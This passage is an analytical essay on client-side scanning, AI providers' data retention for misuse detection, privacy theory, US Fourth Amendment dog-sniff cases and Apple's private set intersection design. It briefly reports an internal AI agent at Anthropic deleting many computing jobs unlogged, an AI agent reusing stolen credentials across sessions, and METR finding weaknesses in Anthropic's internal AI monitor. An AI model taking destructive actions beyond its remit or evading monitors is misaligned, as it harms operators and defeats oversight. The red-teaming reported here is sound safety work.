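The companies that would have to install the scanners have mostly sided with the researchers. In October 2025, EU governments were discussing a Danish version of the Chat Control regulation that could have required messaging apps to scan messages before encrypting them. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation that runs Signal, wrote in Signal's *For a future with privacy, not mass surveillance* (2025) that scanning messages before or after encryption defeats the purpose of encrypting them. She argued that hackers could use the scanner's access instead of breaking the encryption. Signal would leave a market rather than build such a scanner.

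Signal went further in response to a British plan. TechSpot's *Signal attacks UK plan to scan devices for nude images* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, announced a proposal to scan devices to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude pictures. In *Surveillance Is Not Safety* (2026), Signal called promises that the system would run only on the device "cold comfort", because the government would decide what it looked for, "nudity today and political speech tomorrow". Signal thus objects even to a scanner that releases nothing, though it treats expansion to political speech as certain, which no one can know.

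WhatsApp has used a similar argument for longer. In evidence to Ofcom, WhatsApp (2023) compared client-side scanning to a camera in everyone's living room, with an algorithm deciding whether to send the footage to the authorities. This resembles Bostrom's freedom tag. In October 2025, a spokesperson for Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said the Danish proposal still undermined end-to-end encryption, but according to the news agency dpa, Meta did not say whether WhatsApp would leave the EU. WhatsApp has, however, said it would leave Britain, which has about 2% of its users, if the regulator ordered it to scan, according to Index on Censorship's *Breaking Encryption is Legally Unworkable* (2025).

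Meta does not oppose all scanning. In Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026), a joint statement with Google and Snap, Meta promised to continue voluntary detection on its "relevant" services. It also announced that it would remove end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages starting in May 2026, which allows AI to check their content, according to OECD's *Meta Removes End-to-End Encryption from Instagram Messages, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026). This gives some support to the case for client-side scanning. If companies give up encryption, they can read users' messages themselves, and users may have less privacy than a narrow scanner on the phone would have left them.

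Civil-liberties groups reject that choice. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) dismissed as "absurd" a Danish memo claiming that on-device scanning leaves end-to-end encryption intact. The EFF argues that the phone is one of the two ends, so a government with access to the phone has access to the conversation. It considers journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers especially exposed. Index on Censorship argues that weakening encryption breaches the European Convention on Human Rights, citing Podchasov v Russia. The Global Encryption Coalition, which has more than 500 member organisations, has campaigned against earlier versions of Chat Control. Its steering committee includes the European branch of CDT, according to the *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position* (2025).

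Opponents of scanning are currently winning on encrypted messages. Ofcom said in November 2026 that it has no power to regulate devices, although it can still order a messaging company to use accredited scanning software. Martin found no sign that Ofcom had accredited any. EU negotiators have provisionally left end-to-end encrypted content out of Chat Control, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A temporary law lets companies keep scanning unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 2028. Before their next meeting, due on 8 December, the negotiators had not agreed whether the permanent law should limit detection to specific targets and require a judge's approval.

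## The case for keeping the content so that people can investigate

Other critics of trigger-based monitoring accept that software may search private data, but they think an alert alone gives investigators too little information. They want someone to keep the content for a time, in a form that authorised people can read when the detector flags something. Levy and Robinson took this position on child abuse images, arguing that the police need to see the illegal content itself. In 2026 the dispute reached AI services, after Anthropic began requiring business customers to let it keep their conversations with its most capable models for 30 days.

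### What an alert leaves out

The parties fix a trigger before monitoring starts, so it covers only threats that somebody has already thought of. A detector can also fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page company document, describes one such failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working for outside vendors gave feedback on Anthropic's models without the software that normally blocks dangerous biology requests. The setting that disabled the software also disabled the record of its flags. If Anthropic had kept only alerts, it would have had nothing to examine afterward. But it had transcripts, so it checked them with another AI model. Excluding deliberate tests, that model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. These conversations were contractors' work,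 so keeping them intruded little on privacy, but the same search through a hospital's or a law firm's data would intrude much more.

Some attacks also become visible only across many sessions. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example, quoted by Axios, in which somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access and what security tools can detect. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they look like preparation for a break-in. Someone might also send hundreds of variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each had an independent 1% chance of getting past the detector, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would be $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. A detector that judges each request separately would miss the successful one, but the pattern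 would be obvious to an investigator who could read all 300 together.

This is a good reason to store something, but not necessarily to let people read it, because software can compare the sessions. The monitor may not need the full conversations either. In the scheme by Karimi and colleagues, it carries forward only a hidden state, such as a bank customer's running total. But the designer has to know in advance what to record in that state, so investigating a threat nobody foresaw requires the original content.

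Human review matters more when an alert may be wrong. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) argues that people who review flags still add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. Without the content, a company has to decide whether to suspend a customer based only on a label. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, OpenAI's answer is that customers can investigate alerts themselves and hand over material if they want to appeal. Guilty customers have no reason to cooperate, though, so this process mainly helps innocent ones.

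Without a record, even the company may not know what happened. ai.rud.is describes an AI agent inside Anthropic that deleted a large number of computing jobs. Logging and automated monitoring did not cover the employee who started the agent, and staff learned of its actions only from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this.

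Courts also need the content as evidence, because a defendant can dispute what a message meant or who wrote it but can do little to challenge a severity score from a detector whose criteria are secret. OpenAI makes an exception for apparent child abuse images, which it keeps because it has to report them, and this gives the argument some support. Anthropic's published reasons for its own rule, however, concern detecting attacks, with little about prosecution.

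### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and covers the company's "Mythos-class" models. At first these were Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards for general use. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company added the 5.1 versions on 31 August and the 5.2 versions on 9 November. The rule applies wherever customers get the models, including through Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

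In practice, the change affected only organisations with a zero data retention agreement, because Anthropic already kept other customers' conversations. Under these agreements, Anthropic normally stored no prompts or responses, but it did keep the results of its safety classifiers, the software that checks each request. This was already close to an alert-only system, and Anthropic decided it was inadequate for its strongest models.

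Anthropic's stated reason for keeping content is that some attacks show up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives state-sponsored espionage and data extortion as examples. The company also worries about thieves using a business customer's stolen credentials, which is hard to detect without knowing how the account is normally used. It says it does not train models on business customers' data without explicit permission.

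Only a small group of approved reviewers may read the conversations, and every access goes into a log that they cannot alter. Anthropic has changed its description of the other conditions since June, when it published *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*:

| | June 2026 | After the November update |
|---|---|---|
| When staff may read a conversation | After a flag for potential serious harm, or at the customer's written request | Through a "controlled access path", for example after a flag for potential harm |
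| Copying | Reviewers' tools prevent export, copying and downloading | No mention |
| What Anthropic keeps beyond 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or data the law requires it to keep | Data its automated systems have flagged, or data the law requires it to keep |

The June text gave a complete list of reasons for opening a conversation. The page now mentions a flag only as one reason, introduced by "for example", and does not list the others. Anthropic's practice may not have changed, but customers can no longer tell from the page exactly what would lead a person to read their data.

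Thirty days is also a minimum, since *Covered Models* promises deletion after "at least" that long. Anthropic's general policy for business customers, described in *How long do you store my organization's data?*, allows the company to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven. A false alarm can therefore greatly extend how long an innocent customer's conversation stays on file.

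The public evidence that the rule works is thin. According to ai.rud.is's summary of the August risk report, attackers had used hijacked accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and Anthropic caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. That supports comparing requests over time. The following month, Anthropic described an operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. But all the cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the rule does not cover. They show that such attacks happen, but not how many more Anthropic catches by keeping the conversations of customers who previously had zero retention.

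### What the rule cost

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests for AI models, also refused to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Such questions are useful only while developers cannot see them. The retention rule was meant to make the model safer to release, but it also deprived the public of an independent measurement of what the model could do.

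Many regulated companies told Anthropic that letting another supplier hold their data meant notifying all their customers and changing contracts. Rules also restrict who may see privileged legal papers, drug-safety reports and some financial information. A bank might be willing to have someone investigate an alert but unable to let an Anthropic employee do it.

In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be "unpopular" among businesses used to zero retention and might cost it sales, especially if competitors did not follow. It still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks. OpenAI announced days later that it would keep offering zero retention, which the Wall Street Journal interpreted as a bid for Anthropic's dissatisfied customers, according to The Next Web.

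On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers store the conversations themselves. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, though the 30-day retention rule is still the default. Until the system is ready for them, eligible customers may use the Fable models without retention for their own internal applications, but Anthropic can withdraw that permission.

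The temporary exception is hard to reconcile with the claim that retention is essential. Anthropic may have judged that established businesses, which it can select, pose less risk than customers in general. It may also have yielded to commercial pressure. In its published explanation, Anthropic emphasises what customers needed and doesn't estimate how many attacks it might miss while the exception lasts.

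### The police case for access with a warrant

Police forces have argued for decades that somebody should be able to open encrypted data when a judge agrees. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority to tap a phone could obtain both halves. James Comey, then director of the FBI, revived the argument in 2014, complaining that his agents often had a court's permission to read messages but no technical means to do so.

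Supporters of warrant access argue that a judge who can authorise a search of a house, a safe or a telephone line should be able to authorise a search of a phone or a message. Their proposal avoids one of the main objections to client-side scanning, because investigators search only suspects' data rather than everyone's. A judge can also consider facts that no one could have written into a trigger in advance. However, the police cannot know whose data they will need later, so there has to be a way to read everyone's messages.

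Security researchers reply that stored keys attract thieves. Most of the fourteen opponents of client-side scanning made this case in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), a paper on government access to encrypted data. Many services now delete each message key after use, so that someone who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. A service that had to answer warrants for old messages would need to give up that protection. Its store of keys would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service, and the added complexity would introduce new flaws. In 1994 Matt Blaze, who later co-wrote both *Keys Under Doormats* and the paper opposing client-side scanning, found a flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep its encryption while defeating the government's access.

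Systems built for lawful access have also helped the wrong people. In November 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied some information that American police had requested under court orders. Authorised users can misuse their access too. The Next Web reports that Flock Safety, a surveillance company, cut its data retention to seven days in August 2026 after dozens of cases of abuse by police.

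Stored content carries much the same risks as stored keys, and a court can demand it for reasons unrelated to safety. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs in the New York Times' copyright case, OpenAI said customers with zero retention were unaffected because it never had their data. Anthropic's time limit reduces the danger, since a thief would normally get about a month of a customer's conversations, whereas a master key might open years of messages. But the thief might also get up to two years of flagged conversations, which will tend to be sensitive because the detector looks for hacking and dangerous biology.

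This reply is compatible with storing readable content in some cases. Banks and email providers do so every day, and most people accept the risk in return for the service. But the reply means that those who want content kept for investigators have to show that the investigations are worth the additional thefts, leaks and court orders. Neither Anthropic nor the police have published figures that would let an outsider make that comparison. Some cryptographers have tried to reduce the risk with encryption that lets investigators read only what a warrant covers.

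### When an alert might be enough

Someone who holds this view could accept that the company receives only an alert, provided that another trustworthy person can read the content. Anthropic's new system partly meets this condition. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that the system's alerts contain no prompts or responses, and that the customer's security team investigates them. The conversations remain in storage that the customer controls. If a thief has hijacked the customer's account, the customer is the victim and has a strong reason to read them.

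The arrangement works much less well when the customer is the attacker, or when a dishonest employee receives the alerts. A sceptic would then want an independent reviewer, or at least a legal way to make the customer preserve the content and hand it over. Signed hashes, made when the conversations took place, could help show a court that nobody had altered the content since. The content would also have to last long enough for someone to search it again after discovering a new kind of attack, and espionage can go unnoticed for much longer than 30 days.

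Good evidence about the detector would also help. Outsiders would have to measure how often its alerts were wrong and how many attacks it missed, including attacks spread over several accounts, and they would have to try to defeat it. In February and March 2026, a staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own internal use of AI. According to ai.rud.is, the tester found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has fixed. Results like these make it harder to justify giving up the content, because investigators would need it most when the detector had failed.

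## Whether privacy is lost when a machine looks and reports nothing

Suppose Anna's phone compares every photo she takes with a secret list of child abuse images. In ten years she never has a listed picture and the scanner never raises a false alarm, so it sends no alert and no person sees her photos. Nobody hacks the scanner, so the security objections of Abelson and colleagues don't arise. People still disagree about whether Anna has lost anything. Philosophers have discussed similar cases since the 1970s, and American courts have decided several that involved drug-sniffing dogs.

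### Whether somebody has to learn something

On the access account of privacy, Anna loses privacy only if somebody obtains information about her, while on the control account she loses it as soon as she can no longer decide who obtains it. *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (Macnish, 2018) defends the access account. The paper responds to Edward Snowden's disclosure that American and British intelligence agencies were collecting vast amounts of data, most of which no analyst ever read.

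Macnish imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it on a stranger's table. If she hasn't opened it, he has lost control of the diary but has lost no privacy. In another version, the stranger hasn't read the diary but guesses from his face that it contains something embarrassing, so she pretends to have read it and demands £100,000 to keep quiet. His privacy is still intact, yet he is worse off than if she had read every page and done nothing about it. Macnish therefore thinks that taking control of someone's information can do more harm than invading their privacy, because the new controller decides how the information is used and stands to gain from it, while the original owner is harmed.

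Richard Posner, then an American federal judge, applied a similar idea to software. In the newspaper article *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), he wrote that "machine collection and processing of data cannot, as such, invade privacy". He argued that a computer is not sentient and that its sifting keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. In a passage that Young (2006) quotes, he noted that an officer who wanted to examine a flagged conversation would still face the legal limits on intelligence wiretaps.

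Kerr (2019), in *Schrödinger's Robot*, reports that most jurists and scholars who have considered the question side with Posner, although Kerr does not. *Computer Processing and the Law* (2009) quotes a federal appeals court's view that a computer scanning millions of emails for pornography or viruses does not invade anyone's privacy in the emails' contents. The full court later vacated that opinion and dismissed the claim as premature. According to Schneier, in *The Problem With Computer Surveillance*, the US defence department likewise counts data as "collected" only when a person looks at or analyses it.

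But Anna's case differs from the diary case because the scanner opens every photo, whereas the stranger kept the diary shut. A closer comparison would be a stranger who feeds each page through a machine that buzzes if it finds a particular sentence, and the machine never buzzes. Whether the owner has lost privacy then depends on whether a machine's reading counts as access.

In *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, Müller (2009) argues that privacy suffers whether or not machines understand what they read. A machine that understands the data breaches privacy itself; otherwise, a person has to finish the analysis and breaches privacy by doing so. The argument works well against the counterterrorism searches Müller had in mind, which produced long lists of suspects for people to check. It doesn't work for Anna, because her scanner found nothing and left no analysis to finish. On this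 argument, the scan could then have breached her privacy only if the machine understood the data, and Müller accepted that the computers of the time did not. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, rejects the idea that the observer's intelligence determines what counts as an invasion of privacy.

Kerr argues that a machine can diminish someone's privacy without understanding them, if it forms reliable beliefs about them and can act on those beliefs in ways that affect their life. The machine need not be conscious, and no human need know what it has found. On this test, the effect on privacy depends heavily on the detector. Software that compares hashes infers almost nothing about Anna except that her photos are not on the list. A language model that checks her messages for grooming may have to infer who she is talking to, how old they are and what they want from each other before it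 can decide that there is nothing to report. Neither detector reports anything, but the language model has inferred much more about her, at least until it discards its results.

Menges (2020), in *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, offers a version of the control account that does not favour the critics, although the account might seem to. Menges begins with a neighbour who builds a device that can see through walls, points it at a house and never uses it. Most philosophers assume that a control theorist has to say the householder has lost privacy, a conclusion Menges finds implausible.

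To avoid this, Menges borrows a thought experiment about free will. A surgeon has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Obama if he shows any sign of voting otherwise. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, so the chip only monitors him. He could not have voted differently, but the vote still seems to be his own. Menges suggests that privacy requires this kind of control, in which people are the source of whatever others learn about them, even if they could not have stopped others from learning it. Nobody learns anything from the neighbour's unused device, so the householder keeps both control and privacy. On this account, Anna keeps hers too, as long as the software does not count as someone who learns.

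A scan might also wrong Anna without reducing her privacy. Hernández (2025), in a master's thesis, defends the philosopher Carissa Véliz's distinction between privacy as a state and the right to privacy. If the right can be violated without a loss of privacy, an unauthorised scan might violate Anna's right even though nobody knows any more about her than before.

### The power to look

Macnish thinks arguments about privacy distract people from the real harm of mass collection. Republican philosophers have an account of what that harm might be. They define freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power over you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives a standard example of a slave whose kindly master leaves him alone. The slave still isn't free, because the master could start whipping him at any time.

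Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, gives the example of a row of open doors. If a doorkeeper can shut any of them at will, a person who walks through does so only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this "standby" control. In an interview with Marshall after the Snowden leaks, the historian Quentin Skinner applied the idea to surveillance, arguing that people lose liberty when someone has the power to read their emails, whether or not anyone uses it. Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, extends republican concern to people who never find out that they have lost privacy and suffer no interference afterwards.

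If the operator of Anna's scanner can add whatever it likes to the list, it has standby control over her, even if the scanner has never reported anything. Her photos of a demonstration stay private only because the operator has not decided to look for them.

Power does not dominate people if it is properly controlled. Pettit gives the example of Andrea, who hands Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can keep Andrea from her own drink, but he does not dominate her, because he is carrying out her instructions. Republican theorists disagree about what counts as proper control. Some require only that effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain the power. Others require that the people subject to the power share control of it.

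An agreed trigger could meet either standard. If Anna and the other users had approved the list, and nobody could change it without them, the scanner would be much like Bob. A list that the operator can change alone fails both. A secret list that only a public body can change is harder to judge, since users know the general rule but cannot check whether the entries follow it. In the interview, Skinner went further and said that surveillance by itself takes away liberty, but he conceded that security may require some surveillance. He wanted people to know in advance what the authorities monitor, why, and what penalties could follow, and the agencies to answer to parliament. The republican argument therefore counts against some scanners much more than others, depending on who controls the trigger.

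Some philosophers think non-domination is just an obscure name for being reliably free from interference. On their view, the harm to Anna depends on how likely someone is to misuse the scanner, and if that is very unlikely, she has lost very little. Republicans reply that a master who is certain to be kind is still a master. That seems right about slavery, but by the same standard, too much about phones may count as domination. The company that made Anna's phone could already send her an update that copied all her photos, so it had standby control before anyone proposed a scanner. The scanner makes such a change easier and gives governments something to demand. These are reasons to expect more interference, so they fit the doubters' view at least as well as Pettit's.

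The philosopher Niko Kolodny has argued that the evil to avoid is subordination, or being made someone's inferior. Pettit responds in *Domination and Subordination* (2026). Whether the evil is domination or subordination could matter for scanning. A scanner on every phone, including those of ministers and police officers, might not make Anna anyone's inferior, while one installed only on immigrants' phones plainly would. If the same officials controlled both scanners without any check, they would dominate the users of both.

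### What silence tells the authority

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that people have privacy when information about them flows according to the norms of the setting it came from. A patient's diagnosis may go to a specialist, for example, but not to an advertiser. Someone applying the theory asks whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes. Nissenbaum calls these terms the "transmission principle".

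In *When PETs misbehave* (PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies), Balsa and Shvartzshnaider (2023) use the theory to assess client-side scanning. They argue that the norm in liberal societies is that wiretaps require a warrant, and that a scanner breaks this norm by sending the police information without evidence or a judge. This plainly applies to people whom the scanner reports. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider argue that it applies to everyone else too, because the authority can infer from the absence of an alert that a working scanner found nothing.

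The amount this reveals depends on how common the material is. Suppose that a million people use the same phone as Anna, and that 100 of them have a listed image. The scanner catches 90 and never accuses anyone wrongly. Before the scan, an official who knew nothing else about Anna would put the chance that she had a listed image at 1 in 10,000. Afterwards, 999,910 people have triggered no alert, and ten of them have an image, so the chance has fallen to about 1 in 100,000. In general, if a share $p$ of people have the material and the scanner catches a fraction $s$ of them, the chance that someone has it despite the silence is

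$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

Now suppose that a government sets the scanner to look for a protest leaflet that half the population has saved. With $p = 0.5$ and $s = 0.9$, silence lowers the official's estimate of the probability that Anna has the leaflet from 50% to about 9%. In some countries, being fairly sure that she doesn't have it is valuable political information. The silence about abuse images carries about 0.00013 bits, while the silence about the leaflet carries about 0.86, close to the one bit needed to fully answer an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A government that could run many such searches with different triggers would learn a great deal about people who never set off an alert.

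If the official knows that the scanner was working on Anna's phone, the official learns a little about her when it reports nothing. By Macnish's own standard, she may then have lost a little privacy, which is awkward for the access account. In the case of abuse images, the loss is so small that it is hard to see why she should mind. But the authority gets the same information about everyone, which is why Balsa and Shvartzshnaider describe it as a mass flow.

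Balsa and Shvartzshnaider claim only a *prima facie* violation, one that further reasons could justify. They acknowledge that the theory favours established norms, some of which may be bad. Someone who finds a broken norm still has to ask how the new flow of information affects people's interests, how it fits moral and political values, and whether it serves the purposes of the setting. Balsa and Shvartzshnaider do not work through these questions for client-side scanning, and its supporters would say that protecting children answers them.

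The result also depends on which norm the monitoring is compared with. Wiretaps require a warrant, but airports screen every passenger's luggage without one, and email companies check every message for viruses. The norm for photos may have changed since companies began scanning uploads. *Why 2007 Is Not Like 1984* (Simmons, 2007) argues that technology has mostly increased privacy over the past 150 years and that much invasive surveillance is a response to that increase. On this view, encryption changed the norm before scanning did.

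### The American cases on sniffer dogs

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. If an official's action is not a "search", the amendment does not require a warrant or any suspicion. The Supreme Court has said that some methods of looking for contraband are not searches, for reasons that resemble the access account.

In United States v. Place (1983), federal agents at a New York airport suspected Raymond Place of carrying drugs. They took his suitcases to another airport, where a dog reacted to one of them. The court reasoned that a dog's sniff is not a search because it leaves the bag closed and discloses only whether it contains narcotics. Place still won, because the agents had held his luggage for 90 minutes before the sniff.

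In United States v. Jacobsen (1984), employees of a delivery company found white powder in a damaged parcel and called the authorities, and an agent tested a trace of it for cocaine. The court held that the test was not a search because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate interest in possessing cocaine privately. The court reasoned that the agent would have learned nothing of special interest from a negative result. That was reasonable for a single powder and a rare drug, but it would be much less reasonable for the protest leaflet.

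In Illinois v. Caballes (2005), a state trooper stopped Roy Caballes for speeding. While he wrote a warning, a second trooper walked a dog around the car. The dog reacted to the boot, and the officers found marijuana inside. The US Supreme Court allowed the sniff, although the police had no prior reason to suspect drugs, because it did not prolong the stop and could reveal only something that Caballes had no right to possess. Justice Souter objected that dogs make mistakes.

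Two other cases limit the principle. In Kyllo v. United States (2001), agents outside a house used a thermal imager to look for heat from marijuana-growing lamps. The court held that this was a search. The imager showed only rough patterns of heat, but these could reveal details of lawful activities, such as when someone took a bath, and the court treated every detail of a home as private. In Florida v. Jardines (2013), police took a dog to the front door of a house, where it smelled marijuana. The court held that this was also a search, because visitors have implied permission to approach a door and knock, but not to bring a dog to look for evidence. The majority decided the case on property grounds and left the privacy question open, though three of its justices would also have relied on privacy.

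Some of this reasoning fits Anna's scanner well, because possessing the listed images is illegal and a hash comparison could reveal less about her lawful belongings than a dog might. It fits other detectors poorly. A model that looks for grooming or planned cyberattacks has to evaluate words that are usually lawful, so it resembles the thermal imager more than the dog. Anna's phone may also deserve as much protection as a home. In Riley v. California (2014), the court generally required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, noting that searching a phone can reveal more than thoroughly searching a house.

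In the dog cases, the police already had a particular bag, parcel or car in front of them and were not searching the whole population. Justice Brennan, dissenting in Jacobsen, warned that the same reasoning could let the police set up a cocaine detector on a street corner and scan everyone who passed, or drive through a neighbourhood and check every house. Kyllo and Jardines make the search of houses much harder to defend, but the court has not said whether it would allow software that scans everyone as the street-corner detector would.

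The amendment also restricts only the government and those acting for it, so a company that scans voluntarily generally falls outside it. Courts have disagreed about whether police need a warrant to open the files such a company reports. In United States v. Wilson (2021), Google's software had matched four email attachments to known abuse images, and Google reported them without any employee looking at them. An officer then opened them without a warrant. A federal appeals court held that this was an unlawful search, because the officer learned much more from the pictures than Google had learned from the match. Another appeals court had reached the opposite result in United States v. Miller (2020), reasoning that a reliable match had already made the contents virtually certain. Under Posner's principle, a machine's look doesn't invade privacy, so the first invasion occurs when an officer opens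 the file, and the officer may need a warrant to do that.

### Whether people behave differently

Macnish and Skinner both predict that people who might be watched will censor themselves, but neither offers measurements. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney looked for evidence of this in a 2016 study of Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban", using a list of keywords the US Department of Homeland Security had compiled for monitoring social media. With data from January 2012 to August 2014, he compared the articles' monthly views before and after June 2013, when newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents.

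Penney found that views of these articles had been rising before the disclosures, then fell sharply and trended downward until the end of the study. Less sensitive articles about American security agencies lost far fewer readers, so a general decline in Wikipedia's traffic is unlikely to explain the drop.

Penney had only total views, so he could not tell who had stopped reading or why. The news also affects interest in terrorism. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably increased traffic shortly before the disclosures, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. The comparison articles correct for this only if the news affected them in the same way. The timing and the lasting change in the trend are good evidence that publicity about surveillance discouraged some readers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

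The study does not test trigger-only monitoring. In 2013, readers learned that the government was collecting data about them that analysts could search, and nobody had promised that software would discard everything except a match. If they feared that a person would look at their data, such a promise, if credible, might remove much of the effect. If they feared what the government might do later, the promise would help only as far as they trusted it. An experimenter could test this by randomly assigning people to messaging services with no scanning, trigger-only scanning or ordinary retention, telling them which they had, and comparing what they wrote.

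Even that experiment would measure what people believe about a scanner, because an announcement could frighten them when no scanner existed and a secret scanner would not change their behaviour. Roberts would still object to a secret scanner that left Anna exposed to someone's uncontrolled power, but on the access account she would have lost little or no privacy.

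## Matching private files against a secret list

If an operator can scan for anything, users have to trust it to look only for the agreed material. Cryptography can remove the need for some of that trust. It works best when the trigger is a file's presence on a fixed list, because a computer can check this without having to interpret the file. The best-documented design is Apple's system for finding known child abuse images, which the company announced in August 2021 and later abandoned.

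### How Apple's design worked

Apple (2021) described the safeguards in a review of possible threats, and Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues (2021), in *The Apple PSI System*, gave the mathematics. (PSI stands for private set intersection.)

Apple could not legally hold the images, so child-safety organisations had to supply the hashes. Apple would use a hash only if organisations under at least two governments had submitted it independently. The phone used an algorithm called NeuralHash to compute a perceptual hash of each photo.

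The phone then had to compare this hash with a list it could not read. Apple disguised the list using points on an elliptic curve. Computers can add such points and multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to undo the multiplication. A public function turns each listed hash $x$ into a point $H(x)$. Apple multiplies that point by a secret number $\alpha$ and stores the result, $P = \alpha H(x)$, in a table. It also publishes $L = \alpha G$, where $G$ is a standard public point. The table has more cells than hashes, and Apple fills the spare cells with random points. As the blog Educated Guesswork explains, the phone's owner could otherwise learn from an empty cell that certain hashes were not on the list. Every phone gets the same table as part of the operating system.

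For each photo that it uploads to Apple's online storage, the phone prepares an encrypted "safety voucher". It takes the photo's hash $y$, looks up the cell where $y$ would be if it were listed, picks two random numbers $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and computes

$$Q = \beta H(y) + \gamma G, \qquad S = \beta P + \gamma L.$$

The phone locks the voucher with a key made from $S$, then uploads it with $Q$ but without $S$. Apple's server multiplies $Q$ by its secret $\alpha$. If the photo is on the list, then $P = \alpha H(y)$, and the server gets

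$$\alpha Q = \beta\,\alpha H(y) + \gamma\,\alpha G = \beta P + \gamma L = S,$$

which opens the voucher. If the photo is not on the list, $\alpha Q$ has nothing to do with $S$ and the voucher stays shut.

Ordinary numbers can stand in for the points, although they would give no security because anyone could find $\alpha$ by division. Let $\alpha = 5$ and $G = 1$, so $L = 5$, and let the listed picture have $H(x) = 7$, so its cell contains 35. A phone with that picture picks $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 3$. It sends $Q = 2 \times 7 + 3 = 17$ and locks the voucher with $S = 2 \times 35 + 3 \times 5 = 85$. The server computes $5 \times 17 = 85$ and opens the voucher. If the phone's picture had the value 8, $Q$ would be 19 and the server would compute 95, which would not open the voucher because $S$ would still be 85.

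The phone cannot determine which vouchers will open. Otherwise, an offender could test pictures against the list to see which were safe to keep.

Opening this outer layer doesn't show Apple the picture, because the voucher holds the photo's hash and a low-resolution copy inside a second layer of encryption. The phone uses the same secret key for the inner layer of every voucher on the account, and puts a different piece of that key in each one. Apple's server can rebuild the key only when it has enough pieces from matching photos, initially about 30. It can then read the matching vouchers, but not the others, because it can't open their outer layers.

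The number of matches below the threshold could be sensitive, so the phone replaces some vouchers with decoys. A decoy's outer layer always opens, but the piece of key inside is useless. Until an account passes the threshold, the server cannot tell decoys from real matches. Under Bhowmick and colleagues' specification, however, the server can detect which outer layers opened, and therefore that every photo with a shut voucher is not on the list. Apple's claim that its servers learn nothing about a user's photos before the threshold is passed is therefore slightly too strong. Bhowmick and colleagues note that other protocols also hide which layers opened, but not within Apple's limits on communication and computing.

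When an account passes the threshold, a different perceptual hash checks the low-resolution copies. Apple's reviewers then look at the copies. If they confirm that the pictures show child abuse, they disable the account and report it to the US clearing house. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a user who thinks this was a mistake can appeal.

### Splitting the key

A threshold of three shows how the pieces work. Suppose the key is 7 and all arithmetic runs on a clock with 17 hours, so that 17 counts as 0 and 18 as 1. The phone picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 5, and uses them to draw a curve that crosses the vertical axis at the key:

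$$f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x^2 \pmod{17}.$$

Each voucher gets one point on the curve. The first three are $f(1) = 15$, $f(2) = 16$ and $f(3) = 10$. For these positions, the rule that recovers the key is

$$f(0) = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 45 - 48 + 10 = 7.$$

A server with only the first two points can work out only that $f(0) = f(3) - 3$. The missing value, $f(3)$, could be anything from 0 to 16, and each possibility gives a different key. All 17 keys are still equally likely, as they were when the server had no points, so more computing power would not help it find the right one.

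Apple's version works the same way, with a much larger clock and a curve that takes about 30 points to determine. The phone generates the curve, so Apple's servers cannot lower the threshold by themselves. A software update could lower it, but Apple promised to publish the threshold for each version and let users check it on their own phones.

### How a threshold reduces false accusations

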